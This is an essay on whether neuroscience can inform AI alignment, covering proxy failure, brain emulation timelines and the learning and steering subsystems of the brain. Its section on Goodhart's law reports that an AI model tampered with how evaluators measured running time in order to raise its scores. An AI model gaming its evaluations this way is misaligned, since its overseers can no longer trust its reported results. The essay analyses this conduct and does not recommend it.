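Some of the specific models are promising. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) lists an application to the video game Doom in which active inference compared favourably with reinforcement learning. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues for using active inference in machines that have to cope with changing conditions, while acknowledging that conventional methods work well in stable, narrow settings. It also makes a safety-relevant argument that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to reduce its uncertainty about whether its reward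 function is correct, because the reward function lies outside its reasoning. An agent that could doubt its reward function would be an improvement, provided it had some other evidence about what its designer wanted. *Active Inference* (2026) raises the possibility of using the framework to characterise agency in AI systems, much as psychiatric researchers fit models to patients' choices. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to measuring goals would apply here too, since the result would depend on which model the researchers chose to fit.

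Brain research did contribute the hypothesis that layers of the brain exchange predictions and errors, which was formally linked to free energy in 2003. Researchers can test models of this kind against brain recordings. But no recording could support or undermine the general principle, because it rests on statistical physics and a definition of what counts as a thing. Friston and colleagues put their examples from neurobiology in the figure captions, which seems appropriate for illustrations.

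### Paying for rat tails

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead, and residents brought in thousands. People then noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared so they would breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

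In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) see the same pattern in many other places and call it proxy failure. A *regulator* has a goal and steers *agents* towards it by rewarding or selecting them according to a proxy. The regulator can be a colonial government, a market or a peahen choosing a mate. The agents need not be conscious or even active, so the word "agent" covers much more here than it did for Kosoy. Regulators use proxies because they often can't observe the goal directly, can't foresee every consequence of an action, and still have to rank the options.

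John and colleagues expect pressure towards failure under two conditions:

- The proxy has consequences for the agents, so they come to produce more of it, whether by trying or because selection favours those that do.
- The system is complex enough to offer ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal.

Pressure towards proxy failure doesn't always cause it, because selection on the larger system can keep the proxy useful. For example, a firm that rewards useless work may go bankrupt, and a peacock with too cumbersome a tail may die. John and colleagues also suggest that in a more complex system, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to reach the goal. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested this, and that they don't know what a formal model covering all their examples would look like.

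### Drugs and sweeteners

In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the regulator is a circuit that prioritises behaviours, and the agents are the brain's representations of possible actions, which compete for attention and time. Dopamine serves as a proxy for value. Normally it strengthens actions that turned out well for the person. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine signalling directly, so the brain strengthens drug-taking whether or not it helped the person. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, which leads the person to take larger doses and makes everything else seem less worthwhile. John and colleagues explain unhealthy overeating in a similar way. Evolution could not have adapted the brain to every chemical or food that would produce a strong dopamine response.

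Sweetness is a proxy too, for nutrition. Aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so someone can have the sweetness with hardly any of the calories. The taste receptor then no longer tracks energy, but it is odd to call this a failure when many people choose aspartame because they want sweetness without the calories.

Whether a proxy has failed therefore depends on whose goal one considers. One commentator noted that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that taking a drug reflects the addicted person's preferences, in which case nothing has failed. John and colleagues reply that this argument rules out the problem by assumption, and that anyone who claims proxy failure has to name a regulator, a goal and an agent.

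This gives their theory some of the flexibility that critics dislike in the free energy principle. But once someone has named the goal, the theory makes the definite prediction that the proxy will become less reliable if the stakes rise or a new way of faking it appears, unless something constrains it. Addiction fits this prediction, and the effects of drugs on dopamine are well established independently of the theory. The brain therefore provides real evidence for the theory, but only as one more case, which John and colleagues chose because it fitted. They credit AI research with already showing that proxies can fail without anyone intending to cheat.

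### Goodhart's law in machine learning

The pattern is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning, the measure is the reward or score, and researchers have the advantage that they can vary how hard a system pursues it.

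*against proxy* points out that proxies also have benefits, since true values may be too complicated to measure, and examines when maximising a proxy does harm. It draws on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which people care about several things that compete for limited resources but the proxy leaves some of them out. In the river example, suppose the engineer's system has 100 units of money to spend on clear water and fish, and the real value is the sum of the square roots of the spending on each. The proxy counts only the clear water.

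| | Spent on clear water | Spent on fish | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| After spending the spare money | 84 | 16 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| After taking the fish money as well | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the proxy and the real value rise together, so the engineer has good reason to trust the proxy. After that, the engineer can improve the proxy further only by cutting the money spent on the fish. This mathematical result doesn't depend on any facts about brains.

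AI models also raise their scores by interfering with the scoring. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done this in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with how the evaluators measured time. On another set of tasks the rate was below 1%. METR thought this was largely because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. The first set met both of John and colleagues' conditions, since the score was the target and there were ways to raise it without doing the work. The difference between the sets also fits one commentator's argument that pupils can game explicit criteria more easily than a teacher's judgement. Measurements like these teach us more about how AI systems exploit proxies than addiction does.

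### Would more drives help?

Studying the brain may be more useful for learning how to limit the damage from proxy failure. Most people eat, drink, work and see their friends without any one of these taking over. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the brain's many separate goals. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, has distinct circuits for needs such as feeding, drinking and mating. Other circuits learn more flexible goals, and the striatum arbitrates between them. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but together they approximate it better than any one of them pursued to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal. The paper recommends that AI systems likewise have different objectives and ways of operating.

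John and colleagues argued that any system that chooses consistently acts as if it were maximising a single score, however many measures go into that score. If the engineer adds a fish count and a smell test to the gauge reading, her system can still look for the easiest way to raise the total. In their reply to the commentators, they stood by this but agreed that using several measures can reduce the risk of failure or delay it, because one measure may make up for another's weaknesses. They also accepted that drives need not be consistent. If thirst and hunger rank the same drinks differently and nothing combines the rankings, there is no single score to exploit. They cite reinforcement-learning research in which agents with several parallel objectives performed better, particularly when their environment kept changing.

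Addiction suggests a limit to this defence. Addictive drugs act on dopamine, which John and colleagues describe as a signal that combines information from across the brain. Separate drives may stop a hungry animal from eating until it dies of thirst, but they offer less protection against something that corrupts a signal they all share. The engineer's system might have the same weakness if all its objectives reached it through one computer that it could tamper with.

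The idea that separate drives limit proxy failure is still a hypothesis. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support it with examples ranging from genes to game-playing programs, but they report no experiment comparing otherwise similar brains with more and fewer drives. This comparison would be much easier in machines. An engineer could train one system on a combined score and another on the same measures kept separate, then count how often each tampers with the measurements when given the chance.

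## How close neuroscience is to explaining a whole brain

In Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' account of separate drives, the brain sounds manageable. Many sceptics think the real brain is so complicated that nobody will understand it in time to help with alignment. Their argument has three premises:

1. Researchers need a detailed account of how the brain works before they can learn much from it about alignment.
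2. Neuroscientists are a long way from having one.
3. Advanced AI will arrive first.

The argument fails if a rough picture of the brain would be enough. Even if detail is essential, the argument still depends on how fast neuroscience and AI are advancing.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Neuroscientists' methods are hard to judge because nobody has the right answers to compare with their results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring runs the original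 games and records the state of every transistor at every moment.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do after that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They jammed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

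| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as one that adds two digits, and a game fails if it needs the broken circuit while starting up.

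Other standard methods also found patterns that were real but not very informative:

- An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.
- A few transistors switched most often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. None of the examples that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct role in setting the brightness.
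- Average activity in different regions had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
- When the researchers summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

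The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. Engineering students learn this cycle, but none of the methods revealed it, even though the researchers had complete data. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not explain brains.

### How a chip differs from a brain

Brains differ from chips in many ways. Neurons are noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and each typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalising from one to the other, but they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of part, which always responds in the same way to the same input, and the researchers could record or break any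 part of it.

Damaging part of a large mammalian brain may reveal more than damaging part of the chip. All three games use the same general-purpose circuits on the chip, so breaking a circuit reveals little about any particular game. Jonas and Kording agree that parts of the brain are much more specialised. Neuroscientists have also explained some circuits rather well. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a ring of neurons that a fly uses as a compass. As the fly turns, activity moves around the ring to keep track of the turn, and the connections between the neurons explain how. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why a person cares about a river.

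The chip experiment also deliberately tested the methods without a theory of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known that chips contain adding circuits, they could have searched for one. Making the chip repeat a single calculation would also have made the jamming results easier to interpret. Dopamine research did have a theory to guide it, temporal-difference learning. So the experiment is strong evidence against gathering data and hoping an explanation will emerge, but much weaker evidence against neuroscience guided by a good theory.

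It also shows that people can copy a system without explaining it. The copy needed only the wiring and a description of how one transistor behaves. Some researchers hope to copy brains in the same way, an approach called whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which may match only the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might write convincingly in her style. If it were asked about a childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of her brain would either remember the holiday or say that it could not.

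### From worms to people

To emulate a brain, researchers need a connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections), recordings of the neurons' activity, and a computer model that combines the two. Figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, and from a later essay by their project leader, Max Schons, show how far the field has got with each.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once | Most advanced models |
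|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as one for eye movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands of neurons | Parts of feeding and grooming |
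| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | The whole brain, very crudely and with guessed wiring |

Sceptics often cite the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its neural wiring in 1986 after 15 years' work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has built a faithful simulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, also simulates simple sensing and moves in a realistic zigzag. Neither model learns, whereas a real worm can learn that a smell means food.

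The worm's wiring diagram leaves out a lot of chemistry. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which are only one kind of small signalling molecule.

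Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that worms are hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no tracking program can follow all the shapes its body makes. This is a fair explanation of the delay, but Schons also says that each species often needs its own technical breakthroughs, which is discouraging for work on the human brain.

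Work on the fruit fly has gone much faster. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years of manual checking. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map so far. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the map covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and the imaging took seven electron microscopes a year.

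A fairly crude model can already do something with a map like this. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain as if all its neurons were identical. Each neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total reached a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ was

$$w_{ij} = c\,A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them (negative if the connection is inhibitory) and $c$ is a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. A connection with 20 synapses was therefore four times as strong as one with five. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

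This is an impressive result for a model that ignores nearly everything about individual neurons. However, the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model could not fly, court or learn. After the release of the male map, videos spread online of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault, who stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly, examined how they worked and found that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, for example, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input.

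The best data from a mammal come from the MICrONS project, whose results appeared in 2025. They cover one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. Software found the synapses and traced the neurons, and people are still checking the tracing. Checking one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or longer because it has many more branches.

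Brain maps are likely to keep improving faster than recordings of brain activity. Researchers map dead tissue, so they can take as long as they need, but they have to record from a living animal without harming it too much. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to use flies and fish to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, then apply this to larger brains. Nobody yet knows how to make such predictions reliably.

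A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, points out that most existing brain models keep the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form memories or acquire new habits. It therefore leaves out the process that would explain how people acquire goals and attachments. To find out how synapses change over days, researchers would need to image the same synapses repeatedly in an intact brain, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

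### The price of a human brain

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that it will fall to roughly $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $70 million, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $86 billion. Checking a mouse neuron currently costs about $1,000, not including the cost of the images.

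Schons gives these estimates for complete emulations:

- **Fly or larval fish:** three to eight years, with an investment of around $100 million.
- **Mouse:** about $1 billion, some time in the 2030s.
- **Human:** tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s.

He says the human and mouse estimates are optimistic and depend on first succeeding with a small brain. Either project could easily cost ten times as much. He would allow another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human, which could push a human emulation into the 2090s. The first human emulation would be a generic brain pieced together from many people's data, without any particular person's memories.

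The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives similar dates, but it summarises the same research, so it is not independent support. The estimates could change, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation and a large increase in funding might speed up the work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million.

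Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the lack of data on how the brain is wired. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to estimate the wiring from a brain scan too coarse to show individual cells. A bigger computer would have run the simulation faster but done little to make it more accurate.

### The NeuroAI roadmap

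These numbers support the claim that a detailed account of the human brain is far off. Mineault and colleagues accept this in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, but detailed simulation is only one of the seven ways of using neuroscience that they evaluate:

- Model the senses closely, find out why they are so hard to fool, and build the same protection into AI.
- Train models on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, and put them in virtual bodies.
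- Simulate brains in biological detail.
- Build AI around psychologists' models of how people reason.
- Fine-tune existing AI systems on brain data, so that they represent the world more as people do.
- Work out what the brain's own learning signals reward.
- Use neuroscientists' methods to examine the insides of artificial networks.

They sort the proposals by the safety problem each might solve. Some would make AI more robust, so that it copes safely with situations unlike those in its training. Others would help people specify what they want from AI, or check that it works as intended. The simulations might help with all three if they reproduced a human mind along with its safer habits.

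Mineault and colleagues argue that evolution has shaped the brain to constrain people's behaviour, so that they can learn from a society and take part in it. Researchers who understood those constraints might be able to build them into AI. To avoid copying people's faults as well, Mineault and colleagues recommend isolating particular strengths, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds. They also prefer projects that improve safety without making AI much more powerful.

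This is a sensible response to the brain's complexity, because someone could learn why human vision is hard to fool without knowing how memory works. Neuroscience has already inspired methods for examining networks and for defending them against images designed to fool them. However, Mineault and colleagues say many of the proposals are at a very early stage, and the most concrete ones concern perception. Better perception would help the engineer's system recognise pollution in a river, but it would not make the system prefer clean rivers.

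### Which will come first

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Steven Byrnes estimates that the advanced AI that concerns him will arrive in 5 to 25 years. The forum post on brain emulation predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

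The Forecasting Research Institute reports later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. An AI could become dangerous without reaching this demanding milestone, so some of the disagreement may be about which milestone to forecast.

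If Christiano's worry is justified, researchers probably won't have emulated even a fly before advanced AI arrives. Byrnes's range allows time for a fly and quite possibly a mouse, but only its latest dates are late enough for Schons's optimistic date for a human. On the Institute's median dates, advanced AI and a human emulation might arrive at about the same time. That would still be late for alignment, because researchers would need time to experiment on the emulation and turn the results into a method of training AI. So advanced AI will probably come before a complete account of the human brain, though the Institute's panels are a good reason not to be certain.

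AI could also make neuroscience faster. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool for tracing neurons, reduces the amount of checking by people about 80-fold. The Wellcome Trust's estimate for the mouse included $200–300 million for images and $7–21 billion for checking. Taking the middle of each range, an 80-fold cut in the cost of checking would change the total from

$$\$0.25\text{bn} + \$14\text{bn} = \$14.25\text{bn}$$

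to

$$\$0.25\text{bn} + \frac{\$14\text{bn}}{80} \approx \$0.43\text{bn}$$

which is about 33 times cheaper. After that, even free checking would not halve the cost, because most of the remaining expense is for microscopes and tissue. It would also do nothing to shorten the five years that Wellcome allowed for taking the pictures.

For this reason Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps. Many steps have to happen in order, and the speed of chemical processes limits some of them. The forum post reaches a similar conclusion about much more capable AI. It estimates that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months if everything went very well, and realistically over a year. Researchers would have to work out how neurons change with experience, test the method on mice, and then scan a human brain,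 which would require about 16,000 microscopes to finish in a year.

A year is not long, so emulation might still be useful if the transition to more powerful AI were slow or governments paused it. But in that scenario people would already be relying on a very capable AI to do the neuroscience, and they would need a reason to trust it before they had learned anything from the emulation.

### Studying artificial networks instead

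Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of artificial networks, have none of these problems with access. They can read every weight, record every unit, and run the same input a thousand times. They can also change one connection, observe the effect, and then restore the original. Neuroscientists cannot do all of this even with a worm. If the engineer wants to know whether her system is aiming at the gauge, she can examine that system directly, whereas a discovery about brains might not apply to it.

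AI assistance probably widens interpretability's advantage over neuroscience. An AI can run an experiment on an artificial neural network entirely on a computer, but neuroscience also requires physical work, such as slicing a mouse brain. If AI made all computer-based research a hundred times faster, interpretability would gain more than neuroscience.

Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor showed. A modern artificial network is vastly larger than that chip and has no designer who can explain its parts. Jonas and Kording observed in 2017 that complex artificial networks remained opaque even to the people who built them, and took this as a warning that brains might be equally hard to understand if they learn in a similar way. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues could read a map from a language model's activity but could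 not show that the model used it.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares argues that most complicated processes look worse the more closely one examines them. An organisation can seem competent until one learns about the feuds between its vice-presidents, and a program can run smoothly even though decades of hacks and coincidences hold its code together. Biology looks like beautiful engineering until one notices that the eye is installed backwards. Soares recommends being horrified before seeing the details, though slightly less than one would be afterwards, because an unfamiliar system might turn out to be elegant.

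The worm fits his description well. When researchers measured its signals, they found chemicals taking routes outside the wiring diagram, so the diagram explained less than it had seemed to. Dopamine fits to some extent, since researchers have added several complications to the simple account from 1997 and some persistently dispute it. It can still be possible to learn from a messy system. For example, the neurons in a fly's compass are complicated, but what they do together is simple enough to explain in a sentence.

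Soares expects artificial networks to be just as messy, so his argument gives no reason to prefer them to brains. He considers interpretability important groundwork, but someone who untangles a network to control its aims will also discover where it wastes effort or makes mistakes. He expects people to use such discoveries to make AI more powerful before they learn enough to make it safe. Research on how the brain learns could have the same effect, so it matters that Mineault and colleagues prefer projects that add little to AI's power.

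He recommends that we stop developing more powerful AI altogether and look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds. This is consistent with his view that biology is messy, because an upload has to reproduce the mess but nobody has to understand it first. Similarly, the simulated chip ran Donkey Kong even though the people running it didn't know which transistors did what. By Schons's estimates, the halt would have to last about 20 years even if the neuroscience went well, and perhaps 70 if it did not.

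## Whether a rough picture of the brain would be enough

The sceptics' argument from complexity also assumes that researchers need a detailed account of the brain to learn much from it about alignment. But much of an adult brain's complexity may come from what the person has learned, such as irregular French verbs and the faces of old schoolfriends. The rules by which the brain grew and learned may be far simpler. If so, researchers could perhaps work them out without first tracing $10^{14}$ connections.

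### Recipes and results

A network that recognises handwritten digits can have more than 600,000 weights, and reading through them teaches very little. Yet a programmer can describe how to make the network on a single page, by specifying how the units connect (the architecture), what counts as an error (the objective) and how the weights change after an error (the learning rule). Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, recommend understanding networks through these three ingredients. Kording had earlier helped to disable transistors in the Donkey Kong chip, which showed him how little studying a finished system can reveal.

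*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) adds the training data and matches each ingredient to a question about brains. The architecture corresponds to the structure a brain has before experience, and the data corresponds to that experience. The objective might explain why the neurons in a region respond as they do, and the learning rule might explain how the brain adjusts those neurons.

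Steven Byrnes uses the same comparison to answer the argument from complexity. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he says that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is like knowing how to train an image network. Understanding it completely would be like also explaining everything inside the trained network and all the physics of the chips it runs on.

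A short learning rule can still be hard to find. The usual method for training neural networks calculates a separate correction for every weight, and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether brains can do anything similar. *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (Michalowski, 2026) describes an MIT experiment in which mice learned within a week to earn rewards by activating one group of neurons and keeping another quiet. The two groups received opposite error signals, so the brain can apparently send different corrections to different cells, but how it calculates them is a separate question.

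Knowing the recipe also isn't enough to predict exactly what it will produce. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes the link from the ingredients to the trained network as "typically not rigorous". The engineer on the river chose her system's architecture, objective and learning rule, but she still can't tell whether it is aiming at clean water or a low reading. So a recipe for the brain might let someone build a capable system without being able to predict its goals.

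### The genomic bottleneck

The best reason to expect a compact recipe is that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) make a similar calculation for the cortex alone, whose connections would take at least $10^{15}$ bits to list, while the genome has only about $10^9$.

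The rules that genes supply instead can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. But the calculation doesn't prove that the brain's rules are simple. A billion bits could hold the text of about 200 books, and instructions that long would be too detailed to count as a rough picture.

It also doesn't prove that the brain starts out knowing nothing. Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a small genome can carry, using a network that reads handwritten digits. The network reached 98% accuracy when trained from random weights in the usual way. They then trained a much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two units and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one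 from the small one's outputs, and repeated the process.

The resulting genome was 322 times smaller than the network it described. A network built from it read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the weights, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on how the genome had arranged them.

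Reading digits is an easy task, and the cortex would need far greater compression. The innate skill was also narrow. When the researchers switched to pictures of clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to forget the digits. On harder problems, though, compression did help networks learn new tasks. The experiment is still a clear reason not to infer from the genome's small size that the newborn brain is empty. We need evidence about the cortex itself to tell whether it starts out empty or well prepared.

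### Learning and steering

Byrnes thinks most of the brain starts out empty in one sense. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), he says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning. A new flash drive is similar, since nobody can get anything useful from it until someone has stored something on it.

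He divides the brain into two:

- The **learning subsystem** learns from scratch. It consists mainly of the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%.
- The **steering subsystem** works from birth. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it supplies reflexes, innate drives and the rewards that train the rest.

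Byrnes accepts that genes specify the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, so his view is not the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. The steering subsystem can also change, but only in limited ways. For example, one circuit in the hypothalamus of mice makes them more aggressive the more fights they win, which requires little more than a running count of wins.

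The way mice escape from birds illustrates the division. A dark shape growing larger overhead often means that a bird is diving, and a mouse that had to learn this by experience might die before it did. The mouse's brainstem therefore has a bird detector connected directly to a circuit for running away. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes argues that genes could not have connected the escape circuit to the visual cortex instead. The cortex may well learn to recognise birds, but genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. This would explain why mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the brainstem.

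Byrnes also traces every human motive, including the desire for justice, to the steering subsystem. He points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. This is a good argument that a learner of that type needs some source of reward, but it doesn't establish that the hypothalamus and brainstem are the only source in people.

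Byrnes hypothesises that over 90% of the brain learns from scratch. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and gains control only gradually over the first year and beyond. This fits his hypothesis well, but experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. For example, psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs.

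Learning can also begin before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal first opens its eyes, and the visual cortex might learn from them. This could explain why the cortex already has cells that respond to edges at particular angles by the time the eyes open, which looks like innate knowledge. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute almost any early skill to either the brainstem or learning before birth.

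Two other arguments concern anatomy. The first is that every region of the cortex has a broadly similar structure, although some regions process sounds and others plan movements. A single learning method given different inputs would explain this, just as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music. The second concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. If chance decides which nearby signals each cell mixes, genes cannot specify in advance what its output will mean, so the cells that receive it have to learn. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in their wiring at a similar stage of processing. This is good evidence about flies and probably about the cerebellum, but the case for random wiring in the cortex is weaker.

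Byrnes says his confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from how many other facts about the brain he has explained by assuming it. That is some evidence for the hypothesis, but correctly predicting something that other theories got wrong would be stronger evidence.

### Counting types of cell

Many neuroscientists long expected the cortex to contain an exceptional variety of cells. In 2004 Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types. Researchers can now classify neurons by the genes each one uses, and in 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They found the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types, with modest local variations.

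Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with Byrnes's division. They relate the number of cell types $T$ in a region to its number of neurons $N$ with a power law:

$$T = c\,N^{b}$$

The exponent $b$ is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If $b$ were 0.2 and 1.2 respectively, a learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would have only $10^{0.2} \approx 1.6$ times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons as another would have $10^{1.2} \approx 16$ times as many.

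Their explanation is that a learner can improve by adding more copies of the same parts. The human cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly by producing more of the existing types of cell. But innate reactions need specialised parts. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to tax software, where someone has to write out every rule and exception.

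The preprint's acknowledgements credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so it is not independent support for him. The atlases are independent of him, but they can be interpreted in other ways. Many of the cell types in the brainstem may control breathing or swallowing and have little to do with motives. Two areas of cortex could also contain the same cell types but differ in how those cells are innately connected. The counts are therefore better evidence that the steering subsystem is intricate than that the cortex starts without useful content.

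### The case for innate structure

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the mind contains many specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as detecting cheats. Byrnes expects most of them to reject his claim about the cortex. Both sides agree that evolution shaped what people fear and enjoy, but disagree about which parts of the brain it shaped to do this. If people are quick to notice cheating, an evolutionary psychologist might attribute this to reasoning in the cortex that evolved for that purpose. Byrnes would look for an innate signal in the steering subsystem that motivated people to learn about cheats. An engineer who wanted to give an AI this trait would have to copy the reasoning in the first case, but might need only the signal and suitable experience in the second.

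Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because their brains start out highly structured. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, add that natural selection should favour animals with as much innate ability as possible. In their simple model, an animal that responds correctly a fraction $c$ of the time survives each step with probability

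$$1 - k(1 - c)$$

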